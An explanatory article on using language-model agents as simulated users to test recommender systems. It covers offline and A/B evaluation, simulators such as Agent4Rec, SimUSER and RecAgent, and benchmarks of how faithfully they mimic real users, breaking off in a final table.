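# Simulated users in recommender systems and the narrowing of personalised content

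## Recommenders, their tests and the case for simulating users

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks items for each person, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop, news stories or exercises in a learning app. Most recommenders draw on an interaction log, which records what the system displayed and what people then clicked, watched, rated or skipped. A person's exposure is the set of items the recommender shows them. Exposure limits choice because people rarely choose items they are not shown.

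Developers who want to change a recommender have to find out how people would respond to a version nobody has used yet. Some now try it on simulated users first. A simulated user, in the current sense, is a large language model agent that researchers have prompted or trained to act as a particular person or kind of person. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey of language-model agents in recommendation, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 30 papers on such agents from 2024 and 90 from 2025. The share of papers that built simulators rose from 13.3% to 24.7%.

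### How a recommender predicts a choice

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people, without any description of the items. Take four people who have rated four films out of five stars, with some gaps:

| | Heist film | Car-chase film | Courtroom drama | Family drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 1 | ? |
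| Tom | 4 | ? | 2 | 2 |
| Inga | ? | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Malik | 1 | 1 | ? | 5 |

One way to predict whether Ruth would like the family drama is to look at her neighbours in the table, the users whose ratings are similar to hers. Tom is one, and he gave the family drama two stars, so she probably would not like it.

Matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) set out in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reaches the answer another way. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In this table, one number each is enough, and each prediction starts from 3, the average of the twelve known ratings. Ruth gets +2, Tom +1, Inga −1 and Malik −2; the heist and car-chase films get +1 and the two dramas −1. Ruth's predicted rating for the heist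 film is then 3 + (2 × 1) = 5, which matches the table, and the same sum reproduces every other known rating. For the blank cell it gives 3 + (2 × −1) = 1. The system works out the users' and films' numbers from the ratings alone, without being told that two of the films are action films.

Real systems use more numbers, typically 20 to 100 per user and item, and add corrections for harsh raters and for films that nearly everyone likes. To find the numbers, the software minimises this sum over the known ratings:

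(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (squared size of the user's vector + squared size of the item's vector)

The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalises large numbers, so that the model does not fit chance variation in a handful of ratings, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, Ruth's prediction would be a little above 1. A common procedure starts from arbitrary numbers, goes through the known ratings one at a time, and shifts both vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Blank cells do not affect the fit.

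Many services have few ratings and rely mostly on clicks, purchases and viewing time, which makes missing data harder to interpret. As Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a missing interaction need not mean dislike, because the person may never have come across the item.

As people use the service, the log grows, and developers periodically retrain the model by fitting it again with the new entries included. Retraining lets the recommender follow changes in taste, but the new entries are not a fresh sample of what people like, because the previous version of the recommender determined what they saw. If the system predicts one star and therefore never offers Ruth the family drama, her cell stays blank, and the next fit has no rating from her to correct the prediction.

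### Offline tests: replaying the log

The cheapest way to test a recommender is to hide part of the log, train on the rest, and check whether the system ranks the hidden items highly. This method, called offline evaluation, needs no live users, and anyone with the same dataset can repeat it. According to a count cited by Mancino and colleagues, more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on it.

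The two most widely used scores are Recall@K and NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Recall@K is the share of a person's hidden items that appear in the system's top K. If Ruth went on to watch four films and the top ten contains three of them, Recall@10 is 0.75. NDCG@K also gives more credit for hits near the top of the list. In the usual version, a hit in first place earns 1 point, a hit in second place 0.63 and a hit in third place 0.5, and the total is divided by the best total possible. If two films are hidden and the list has three places, hits in first and third place earn 1.5 points out of a possible 1.63, which gives a score of 0.92. Hits in second and third place score 0.69, although recall is perfect in both cases.

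Both scores count a recommendation as right only if it matches something in the log, so a film that Ruth would have loved but was never shown counts as a miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) aims to fix this weakness. The problem is worse because the gaps in a log depend on what the old system displayed, which gives an advantage to a new system that resembles it.

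*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets to test how much this distorts the results. Each pairs an ordinary, patchy log with a much fuller record of some people's reactions. For the film-rating service MovieLens, 51 users had judged a pool of films that several algorithms had recommended. For the Chinese video app Kuaishou, 1,411 users had been through nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers ranked about a hundred configurations of standard recommenders on the patchy log and again on the fuller record. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

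On MovieLens the agreement was weak. The best version of the offline test reached 0.29 when the target was a top ten of films that people were very interested in. On the Kuaishou data every version scored below zero, between −0.17 and −0.59, so systems that looked better on the log tended to do worse on the fuller record. The set-up may partly explain the Kuaishou figures, since that test ignored the order of events and treated the fraction of a video watched as a rating, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

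Other evidence suggests that offline scores can screen candidate recommenders, at least on some platforms. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six artificial environments and found that offline scores tracked performance in use, though further gains in the scores brought smaller and smaller improvements. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large live experiment at the online retailer OTTO in which some carefully chosen offline metrics predicted purchases.

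Statisticians can also reweight a log. If the old system showed a film to one visitor in ten and the new one would show it to five in ten, each recorded reaction to that film counts five times. This removes the bias on average but makes the estimate noisier, and it doesn't work for items the old system never showed.

### A/B tests: trying it on real people

An A/B test avoids that problem by running the new system. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives each group a different version, and compares the average clicks, viewing time or revenue. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the versions.

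Łajewska (2026) of Amazon notes in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* that each live test needs enough visitors, engineering work and typically weeks of data. A bad version also annoys real users while the test runs, and some of them leave. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, describe a case where the damage is hard to undo, because new users of YouTube Music go through the screen for picking artists they like only once. Their live test of a new version of the screen, on about 134,000 users, put the change in the number of artists selected between a 5% fall and a 3% rise, so it did not show whether the new version was better.

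Noise of this kind can make the worse algorithm win an A/B test. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, repeated a comparison of two fairly similar algorithms 10,000 times in an experimental environment. Comparing group averages, as is usual, favoured the worse algorithm in 27% of trials, while comparing estimates from a reweighted log did so in 9%. The log gave a rougher estimate of each algorithm, but both estimates used data from the same people, so their chance errors moved together and largely cancelled in the difference. The two groups in an A/B test have separate errors, which add up. The result depends on having a log that covers both algorithms well, and it does not show that offline testing is reliable in general.

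These tests have limits that more traffic cannot fix. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that people in the two groups influence one another, which blurs the comparison, and that outside researchers can rarely run such tests or see the results. A test of a few weeks also shows little about how a recommender affects someone's habits over years.

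### Simulators before language models

A simulated user can respond to any list of recommendations, including one that no real person has seen, as often as the developer likes and without driving away a customer. Researchers were building simulated users well before language models were good enough to play the role.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, used about 400 million records to simulate customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. One neural network generated customers with search requests. Another learned to imitate how customers respond, and was rewarded whenever a third network, trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones, classified its sessions as real. The researchers then trained a search engine with these simulated customers by trial and error and put it on the live site, where 10.1% of result pages led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two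 engines trained directly on the records.

They also found that a powerful learning algorithm could learn strategies that sold well in the virtual shop but badly in the real one, a problem that persists today. The simulator was most accurate when the new strategy resembled the old one, but then there was little to gain from switching. They therefore penalised unusually large departures from past practice, which gives up some of the possible improvement for safety.

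Google's RecSim took the opposite approach. Developers specify the simulated users' distribution of interests, how they choose from a list, and how their satisfaction or interests change after each choice. This lets researchers study one mechanism at a time, over any number of rounds, but the results depend on the rules the developers chose. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), introducing *RecSim*, acknowledged that faithful simulation of all user behaviour was not an explicit goal. Their successor tool, presented in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021), was partly an attempt to bring simulation closer to real applications.

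A statistical simulator can do very well on a narrow task. For the YouTube Music screen, Hsu and colleagues trained one network to generate plausible musical tastes and another to simulate whether a user would select each artist, skip it or quit. Their simulation of 200,000 users predicted a 1.36% rise in artists selected under the new version. When the company launched that version, the logs of 500,000 real users showed a rise of 1.17%. The margins of error on both figures just include zero, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers attribute the success to the new version not being radically different from the ones in the training data.

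These simulators had no grasp of content. A simulated Taobao customer could buy, turn the page or leave, but it was reacting to a list of numbers. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the engine for recommending 27 numbers instead of a product. Such a customer cannot respond to the wording of a headline or explain why it left. A simulator learned from logs also needs logs of the activity it simulates, which a developer with a new idea does not have. A language model can take descriptions of a person and an item in ordinary words and produce a reaction even if the item appears in no log, though a real person might not react the same way.

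### Three jobs for simulated users

Researchers use the new simulated users for three kinds of work, and one early system, Agent4Rec, did all three. Its 1,000 agents have tastes drawn from real rating histories. In *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say they built it because of the gap between offline scores and live performance.

The most obvious use of simulated users is as test subjects. The agents browse the output of competing recommenders, and the developer compares what they watch, how they rate it and when they leave. Łajewska proposes screening designs this way before A/B tests, so that only promising ones reach real customers.

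Simulated users also provide training data. Zhang and colleagues fed their agents' reactions back into the recommenders as extra examples. This is most attractive where real data is scarce, as with a new item, a new user, or a service whose privacy rules prevent access to its logs. Errors in the simulated reactions matter differently in this use, because the recommender learns from them.

The last use of simulated users is to stand in for a whole population over a long period. In a closed-loop simulation, the agents' choices are logged, the recommender retrains on them, and the cycle repeats for many rounds. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls this the primary method for studying long-term effects when live experiments are infeasible. This use is also the hardest to check. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) observes that inferring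 long-term outcomes from short-term ones is already difficult with human subjects. With simulated subjects, researchers must also justify inferring what people would click from what the agents click.

This raises two questions. Are simulated users faithful to the people they replace, and on which measures? Do loops that run on learned or simulated preferences narrow what people see? The answers are linked, because Lin and colleagues warn that small mistakes in how simulated users respond can compound from round to round in a closed loop, so a simulation may show narrowing caused by its agents or miss narrowing that real people would experience.

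## How a language-model agent plays a user

A language model takes in text and produces text, so researchers write a program around it to make it act as a user. The program describes a person and a screen of recommendations in words, prompts the model for that person's response, and turns the output into a click, a rating or an exit. Lin and colleagues divide such an agent into the model itself, a controller that manages how it is prompted, a profile, a memory and a set of tools. In a simulated user, the profile and the memory matter most, because they hold nearly all the information the model is given about the person.

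Later researchers usually build on Agent4Rec or compare their own designs with it. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it in 2024. Each of its 1,000 agents stands for a real person in MovieLens-1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings. The agents all run on GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. A full run took about 50 minutes and cost about $16.

### Writing the profile

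The profile starts from 25 films drawn at random from the person's history. The program lists them by rating and prompts the model to describe the person's tastes, mainly by genre and without naming films, and to give a reason for each. It also prompts the model to describe the kinds of film the person rates high and low. The agent's later prompts include the tastes and the kinds of film rated high, but omit the reasons and the kinds rated low.

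The other half of the profile consists of three traits, which the program computes from the person's ratings:

- activity = the number of films the person has rated
- conformity = the average, over those films, of (the person's rating − the film's average rating)²
- diversity = the number of different genres among those films

Someone who gave 5, 2 and 4 stars to films that average 4, 3.5 and 4 has a conformity score of (1 + 2.25 + 0) / 3 = 1.08. The name is misleading, since a higher score means the person agrees less with other raters.

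The program sorts people into three tiers on each trait and puts a stock description of the tier into the prompt instead of these numbers. An agent in the lowest activity tier is told that watching a film is "almost a legendary event" for it and that it leaves at the slightest dissatisfaction. An agent in the highest tier is told that it watches nearly everything and puts up with bad recommendations. The activity tiers split the agents 6:3:1 from lowest to highest, so only one in ten is a keen viewer.

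When Zhang and colleagues removed these descriptions, agents from the three activity tiers all watched about the same number of films. Some of the differences in diversity remained, because the taste summary already includes genres.

### One session, page by page

Agent4Rec shows four films per page, for at most five pages. The session below is invented. Its user, Nadia, has rated 180 films, likes offbeat crime comedies and character dramas, and falls in the middle tier on all three traits. The films on her first page and their average ratings come from an example list in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

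| Step | What enters the prompt | What comes back | What the program logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1: react | Tastes and trait descriptions; *Austin Powers* (average 3.71), *Get Shorty* (3.62), *The Full Monty* (3.87), *Being John Malkovich* (4.13), each with a one-sentence summary | All but *Austin Powers* fit. Watch two: *Get Shorty*, 4 stars; *Being John Malkovich*, 5 stars; a sentence of feeling about each | Four exposures, two views, two ratings, and a dislike for *Austin Powers* |
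| Page 1: reflect | The memory of page 1 | Satisfied, because two films suited her | The feeling, in memory |
| Page 1: stay or leave | Activity description, page number, the stored feeling | Positive, not tired, next page | A page turn |
| Page 2: react | The same profile; the memory of page 1; *The Breakfast Club*, *Desperately Seeking Susan*, *Mary Poppins*, *Bull Durham* | Only *The Breakfast Club* fits. Watch it, 3 stars | Four exposures, one view, one rating, three dislikes |
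| Page 2: reflect, then stay or leave | The memory of both pages, then the activity description and the stored feelings | Unsatisfied; negative; exit | The feeling, and an exit on page 2 |
| Interview | A request to score the recommender from 1 to 10 and explain | 6, because the first page suited her and the second did not | The score and the explanation |

The model "watches" a film only by naming it. The prompt instructs the model to imagine seeing the film for the first time, then give a rating and a sentence about how it felt. It also instructs the model to consider the activity and diversity traits when deciding how many films to watch, and the conformity trait when rating them.

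The agent's memory holds facts, such as which films it watched, and feelings, such as satisfaction and tiredness. The program stores each entry both as a sentence and as a vector that captures its meaning. Before each decision, the program uses the vectors to find the entries most relevant to the situation and pastes their sentences into the prompt. Afterwards, it adds the new events to memory. After a set number of actions, it also prompts the model to write a reflection that sums up how satisfied the user is.

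Agent4Rec's memory is partly unreliable because it lists films as disliked when the agent has only turned them down. One sample entry lists *The Full Monty* both as watched, with three stars, and as disliked. The next prompt includes such an entry as a fact about the user.

### Where the answers come from

Nadia's own data entered the session as a summary of 25 ratings and three trait scores, each reduced to a tier. The rest came from the designers, the language model, and the people whose average ratings appear beside each film.

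An agent's decision to leave depends mostly on the designers' choices. MovieLens records ratings but not when people stopped browsing, so the link between how many films someone has rated and how patient they are comes from the tier descriptions, not the data. The prompt also describes going beyond two pages as a little tiring, beyond three as tiring and beyond four as very tiring. In Agent4Rec's runs, the average exit page was between 2.99 and 3.17 for all five recommenders, including one that picked films at random. The prompt's wording probably explains much of why these averages are so close.

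The agents' information about films comes from the language model, which wrote each film's summary from the title alone. The program dropped any film whose genre the model got wrong, which lowers the risk that an agent reacts to an invented plot. But this also limits the catalogue to films the model recognises, so the simulation is of little use for studying how people respond to obscure ones.

The model also adds its own ideas about people. In a sample taste summary, it describes one user as an "adventure seeker" based on ratings of three stars out of five for *Jurassic Park* and *Titanic*, which are weak evidence of a passion. In a sample interview, the agent scores the recommender 6 out of 10 and explains the score by calling itself an "Occasional Viewer" and a "Cinematic Trailblazer", both labels from its own prompt. The explanation helps show which parts of the prompt the model picked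 up, but it isn't independent evidence about the real person.

In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents an empty user profile and ten MovieLens films, and asked them to find the three that a real user had rated. Random picking would find 30% of them on average. Agents that saw only the titles found 29%, and agents that saw only each film's popularity found 49%. On the same task, the best profile in the paper's main experiment reached 40%.

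Choosing films by popularity alone works because people mostly watch popular films, and films drawn at random are mostly less popular. When the researchers chose the other films to match the real ones in popularity and average rating, the popularity-only score fell to 40%. In an easier version with three real films out of six, it fell from 74% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from chance. An agent can therefore pick the right films without having learned anything about its user. Wanyan and colleagues add that models may have memorised parts of MovieLens, although their test gives only indirect evidence.

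### Adding to the person

One response is to tell the model more about who the user is. Bougie and Watanabe (2025) argue in *SimUSER* that earlier simulators neglected age, occupation and personality. Most logs don't contain these facts, so SimUSER infers them. The model summarises up to 50 of the person's ratings and proposes five candidate personas, each with an age, an occupation and scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion.

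To choose among the five, the model plays each persona in turn and rates batches of items from the person's own history and from other people's histories. The persona's score is

(sum of its ratings for the person's own batches) − (sum of its ratings for other people's batches)

Suppose one candidate rates the person's own batches 4 and 5 and the strangers' batches 3 and 2. Its score is 9 − 5 = 4. Another candidate rates the person's own batches 4 and 4 and the strangers' batches 4 and 3. Its score is 8 − 7 = 1, so the first candidate wins.

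The test shows that the model associates this kind of person with these films. That association could make the agent's choices more accurate even if the persona is wrong, or it could just introduce a stereotype. In SimUSER's runs, agents averaging 19.6 years old browsed more than those averaging 40.2. Bougie and Watanabe suggest that younger people adapt more readily and explore more. The model may instead be reproducing a common belief about young people.

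The evidence for personas is also hard to interpret. On MovieLens, SimUSER's typical error in predicting a rating was 0.50 stars with the persona and 0.58 without it. But the version without a persona also lacked the summary of the person's tastes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age or personality.

Language models tend to be too positive, so SimUSER also gives each agent a pickiness label based on the user's average rating. Users who average 4.5 or more are "not picky", those below 3.5 are "extremely picky", and everyone else is "moderately picky".

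Wanyan and colleagues take the opposite view of demographics and leave them out, to keep stereotypes from driving the agents' choices. Agent4Rec omits them too, partly for privacy. Their complaint about earlier profiles is that the designer fixes the list of attributes in advance. Sensitivity to price may explain a lot about a shopper and nothing about someone choosing films on a service where every film costs the same. Their system, APG4RecSim, builds the profile in three stages:

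1. The model reads the person's history three times and lists every trait that might explain it. Repeating the step catches traits that a single reading would miss.
2. The model merges duplicates and rewrites the traits in terms of the information the catalogue provides. It also receives a description of the task, such as ranking items or rating them.
3. The system divides the task into decision steps, such as ruling items out and then comparing the rest. It changes one trait at a time, for instance by reversing it, and checks whether the agent's answer at each step changes. Traits that alter a decision stay attached to that step, and the system gives the others less weight or merges them.

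An APG4RecSim profile adds no new facts about the person, but it selects facts and specifies when the model should use them. On the hardest version of the film-picking task, with one real film among ten, agents with these profiles found it 20% of the time. Agents with profiles in the style of Agent4Rec found it 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, although the researchers had reduced those profiles to the person's tastes and the reasons for them. On Amazon books the gap was much smaller, 45% against 42.5%. On MovieLens, with five real films among ten, the APG4RecSim profile did no better than an empty one.

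A weakness of the third stage is that it finds the traits that change the model's answer, which may not be the traits that would change the person's. Using a newer model did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o mini, the share of real films found in the three-of-ten test fell from 40% to 37%.

### Adding to the items

Agent4Rec's simulated users choose items based on a title, an average rating and a one-sentence summary. People browsing a real service also see pictures. SimUSER uses GPT-4o to write a caption for each item's thumbnail, covering details such as its mood and selling points, and adds the caption to the prompt. A second model checks each factual claim in the caption, so that agents don't choose films because of details that aren't in the picture.

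To test whether images affected the agents' choices, Bougie and Watanabe offered 100 agents 100 films, illustrated with the original poster, a random frame from the trailer or a blue-tinted copy of the poster. The agents clicked most on films with the original poster. They worked from captions of the images, so the result depends on what the captioning model described. The experiment did not compare the agents with people.

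SimUSER also gives the agent a map of relationships among users, films, actors and ratings, known as a knowledge graph. When the agent considers a film, the program looks up similar ones and shows how people rated them. It measures similarity by counting paths through the map:

similarity = 2 × (paths between film A and film B) / (paths from A back to itself + paths from B back to itself)

Suppose the paths run through actors, film A has three actors, film B has five, and they share two. Then the similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.5. Dividing by the number of paths from each film back to itself keeps films with large casts from seeming similar to everything. The program combines this figure with a comparable score for the user and the film, and passes the three best matches to the model.

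SimUSER's graph provides real evidence, though much of it comes from other people's behaviour. The graph mattered more than the persona. Without it, the typical error on MovieLens rose from 0.50 to 0.63 stars. It helped particularly with films the model did not recognise. Errors rose for every simulator on such films, but less for SimUSER, which could compare them with familiar ones.

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from Meta that reports no experimental results, considers three ways to represent short videos for a simulated user. Text descriptions are flexible and take little computation, but they miss sarcasm, mood and music. A model that takes in the video and sound directly misses less, but each video fills far more of its input, and such models usually reason less well. The third option represents each video by a code whose first characters stand for its broad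 subject and whose later ones add detail. Codes are compact, but the model needs extra training to learn them, and more training as new content arrives.

### Friends, longer memories and requests

Nadia made her choices alone, but people also hear about films from friends. RecAgent, which appeared a few months before Agent4Rec, simulates this too. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a sandbox where agents can search, browse, click, turn pages, chat with one another and post to all their friends. If one agent praises *Interstellar* to another, the remark is stored in the second agent's memory and may affect its later searches.

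RecAgent's profiles include a name, age, gender, career, personality and interests. They also include behaviour types, such as "critic" or "chatter", from a list of five that ChatGPT generated. Researchers can write the profiles by hand, take them from real data or have a GPT model complete them. The last method can produce many profiles quickly, but they may not correspond to real people.

A busier life needs a more selective memory. RecAgent condenses each event into a short sentence and scores its importance. The sentence enters short-term memory, and moves to long-term memory only after enough similar events have reinforced it. Long-term memories then fade, with a chance of being forgotten proportional to

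1 − (importance + recency) / 2 × max(recency^β, δ)

Importance and recency run from 0 to 1, β controls how fast memories fade, and δ is a floor that gives important old memories some chance of being kept. With β = 2 and δ = 0.2, a memory of importance 0.8 scores 0.31 when it is recent (recency 0.9) and 0.91 when it is old (recency 0.1). The shape of this curve comes from studies of human forgetting.

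In one trial, five agents watched the same film and then talked about it with their friends. Their scores for the film ranged mostly from 3 to 8 out of 10 at first, and later clustered at 6 and 7. The agents influenced one another, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the size of the effect with that in real groups of friends. In a separate test, human judges rated the believability of the agents' chats and posts. Most scores were above 4 out of 5 early on, but after 15 rounds all were below 4. The researchers suspect that the memory had grown so full that the model could no longer retrieve the relevant information.

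RecoWorld lets simulated users make requests of the recommender. For each item, the language model reasons about how the user would respond, picks an action such as watching for 20 seconds or skipping, and updates a short note on the user's state of mind. When the user is about to leave, the model can instead make a request, such as "more interesting content". The recommender then prepares a new list and the session continues. Liu and colleagues want to use these sessions to train recommenders to follow instructions, rewarding them for longer sessions and for users who come back sooner.

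In the paper's worked example, GPT-4.1 played a user described only as a 30-year-old man who was interested in deep-sea fishing and had liked videos of UFC, a mixed martial arts league. The simulated user watched a fishing video for 20 seconds and a fight for 30, and skipped a hairstyling video. It then left a second fight after 15 seconds for the sake of variety. Some fans would do that, but others would watch fights all evening. The profile doesn't indicate which kind this man is, so the preference for variety came from the model.

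### A user with three ratings

Ruth, from the earlier example, has rated only three films. She gave five stars each to a heist film and a car-chase film, and one star to a courtroom drama. What kind of agent would be built from these ratings?

In Agent4Rec, a user who has rated only three films has an activity score of 3. This puts her in the lowest tier, among people who hardly ever watch anything and leave at once if disappointed, though she may only have joined recently. Three films also cover few genres, so she would be in the lowest tier for diversity, whose description allows for no variety. Both scores are counts that grow as people rate more films, so they don't distinguish a new user from one with narrow tastes. This is a serious problem for anyone using such agents to study whether recommenders narrow what people watch.

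Her conformity score is no more stable. Using the average ratings from the four-person example, it is 3.33, tied with Malik's for the highest of the four. If she had given the car-chase film three stars instead of five, it would have been 1.85. In SimUSER, her average rating of 3.67 makes her "moderately picky", but before she rated the courtroom drama, her average was 5 and she was "not picky". Her persona would be little more than a guess, since a 22-year-old student and a 45-year-old mechanic could both plausibly love heists and car chases.

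Now the recommender offers Ruth the family drama. Her ratings can't show whether she dislikes dramas, courtrooms or that one film. Agent4Rec would have discarded the summary of her low ratings, so the model would have to infer what a fan of heists and car chases thinks of family dramas. SimUSER's graph could at least show how people rated related films, which is close to what collaborative filtering does. In RecoWorld, the real Ruth could clear this up by typing that she likes dramas but not trials. A simulated Ruth could type the same sentence, but it would be a guess based on the same three ratings.

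Published tests come close to her case but do not cover it. Bougie and Watanabe tested histories as short as five logged items and found that errors generally shrank as the history grew. Wanyan and colleagues also tested five-item histories, using Amazon books. Agents with a generated profile identified about 62% of the real choices, and agents given just the list of five books identified about 60%. With a list of ten, the figure dropped to 54%, and with fifteen it rose to 64%. If the agents relied mainly on the person's history, one would expect a steadier improvement.

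An agent with a thin profile can look accurate. When Wanyan and colleagues asked agents to rate books, those with an empty profile gave almost everything three to five stars. Their typical error was 1.01 stars, compared with 1.10 to 1.15 for agents with generated profiles, because a guess in that range is seldom far off. But the agents with empty profiles were not imitating anyone in particular. Similarly, two newcomers with the same three ratings as Ruth would get almost the same agent, however different they were.

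## What it means for a simulated user to be faithful

A simulated user's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches that of the real people it stands for, on a stated measure. The measure matters because an agent can match people in one respect and miss them in another. Researchers look for at least five kinds of match:

- The same next action: on the same page, the agent clicks what the person clicked.
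- Realistic sequences: when the agent browses on its own, its visits have about the right length and order of events.
- The right differences between kinds of user: simulated bargain hunters differ from simulated big spenders as the real groups do.
- The right totals: over all users together, figures such as the click rate come out right.
- The right contrast between two recommenders: switching from one to the other changes behaviour by the same amount in the simulation as in life.

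A click rate is a level, meaning a single quantity. An A/B test measures a contrast, which is the difference between two levels.

A simulator can succeed on one of these and fail on another. Suppose the real Ruth clicks on a heist film and skips a family drama, and the real Malik does the opposite. If the simulated Ruth and Malik swap choices, the click rate is still correct at 50%, but every individual prediction is wrong. Or suppose real users have a one in ten chance of leaving after each page. A simulator that always turns to the next page predicts nine out of ten actions correctly, but it would never leave when run on its own.

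### UserArena: measuring each kind separately

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine simulators on next actions, sequences, differences between kinds of user, and totals. For the contrast between two recommenders, the researchers tested five of the nine and three untuned language models. Their records come from one of Asia's largest shopping platforms and cover 64,729 visits by 11,010 people, with 577,670 actions of 13 types, such as scrolling, opening a product page and adding to the cart. They rebuilt the pages so that a simulator can open any product on display, including ones the real shopper ignored. They also linked successive visits for 5,768 of the shoppers, about ten per person.

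They run each simulator in two ways. In replay, the simulator starts from a recorded moment in a real visit and predicts the next action, then moves to the next recorded moment whatever it predicted. In rollout, its own actions determine what it sees next, until the visit ends. The measures run from L0 to L4:

- L0 is the share of outputs that the shop software can carry out.
- L1 uses replay. Its accuracy score requires the right type of action and, for a click, the right product. It leaves out scrolling and gives rare actions such as buying as much weight as common ones.
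- L2 uses rollout, as do L3 and L4. It compares what shoppers do after opening a product page, and how many actions a visit contains.
- L3 groups shoppers by past activity, tendency to buy and range of interests. Within each group it compares real and simulated behaviour on eight features, including visit length and the prices of products. A perfect match scores 1.
- L4 compares totals: clicks per action on the main feed, cart additions per click, and how visits end.

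L3 tests differences between groups only indirectly. A simulator that gave every group the same average behaviour would lose points only to the extent that the real groups differ.

The researchers compare two mixes of behaviour using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Suppose 80% of real shoppers go back to the feed after viewing a product and 20% add it to the cart, while 60% of simulated shoppers go back and 40% add it. The divergence is only 0.035, although the simulator has doubled the share of cart additions.

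The table below gives results for linked visits. All the simulators ran on the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B. A/B Agent, from *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and STA both work from screenshots. AlignUSER learns by comparing what shoppers did with what they could have done. OPTD, designed by Zhao and colleagues, learns from a second copy of the model that also receives a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole record. The summary names no products or actions. At each step OPTD writes its own answer, and training moves its word choices towards those of the second copy.

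| Simulator | Next action right (L1) | Divergence in decisions after viewing a product (L2) | Error in actions per visit (L2) | Match within groups (L3) | Error in click rate (L4) | Error in cart additions per click (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | 14.6% | 0.154 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.410 | 1.163 |
| SimUSER | 16.3% | 0.039 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.350 |
| AlignUSER | 19.3% | 0.037 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.049 | 0.146 |
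| A/B Agent | 2.7% | 0.571 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| STA | 29.2% | 0.047 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.158 |
| OPTD | 29.7% | 0.028 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.140 |

OPTD did best overall, but it predicted only about 30% of next actions correctly. Nobody knows how high that figure could go, since a shopper might not do the same thing twice in the same situation. The average length of OPTD's simulated visits was still within one action of the real average.

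A/B Agent had the worst score for next actions and the best for cart additions per click. The good score means little, because only about half of A/B Agent's outputs were valid and the divergence between how its visits and real visits ended was 0.80. The comparison also puts A/B Agent at a disadvantage, since its designers built it for another website and larger models. Even within L2, the ranking depends on the measure. SimUSER beat Agent4Rec on decisions after viewing a product but was further off on the length of visits.

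Whether a simulated user looks human is a separate question. Zhao and colleagues showed annotators 200 pairs of visits, each with one real visit and one simulated by OPTD. The annotators correctly identified the simulated visit in 38.7% of their answers, picked the real one by mistake in 26.3%, and were unsure in the rest. When they did choose, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

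To test contrasts, the researchers used the platform's earlier A/B test of two ways of ranking products. They gave each version 5,000 simulated shoppers and divided the simulated change in click rate by the real change, so a perfect result would be 1.

| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3.5-2B | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.02 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.16 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.19 |
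| STA | 0.30 |
| OPTD | 0.71 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.15 |

AlignUSER's linked visits ended in almost the right proportions, with a divergence of 0.01, but the simulator showed only 2% of the real effect. A simulator could produce this pattern by clicking about as often as shoppers usually do, whatever is on the page. The two GPT-6 models, which were not tuned on the platform's records, reacted too strongly.

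All eight simulators favoured the same version as the real shoppers did. But this was a single A/B test, and the paper gives no margins of error for the ratios. A ratio of 0.004 or 0.02 could easily have been negative.

### Agent4Rec's taste test in counts

The same kind of fidelity can also look good or bad depending on how it is scored. Zhang and colleagues gave each Agent4Rec agent 20 films and asked it to identify the ones that the real user it simulated had rated. They varied the ratio of rated to unrated films from 1:1 to 1:9. Recall is the share of the rated films that the agent picked, precision is the share of its picks that were right, and accuracy is the share of all 20 judgements that were right.

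| | 10 rated films, 10 others (1:1) | 2 rated films, 18 others (1:9) |
|---|---|---|
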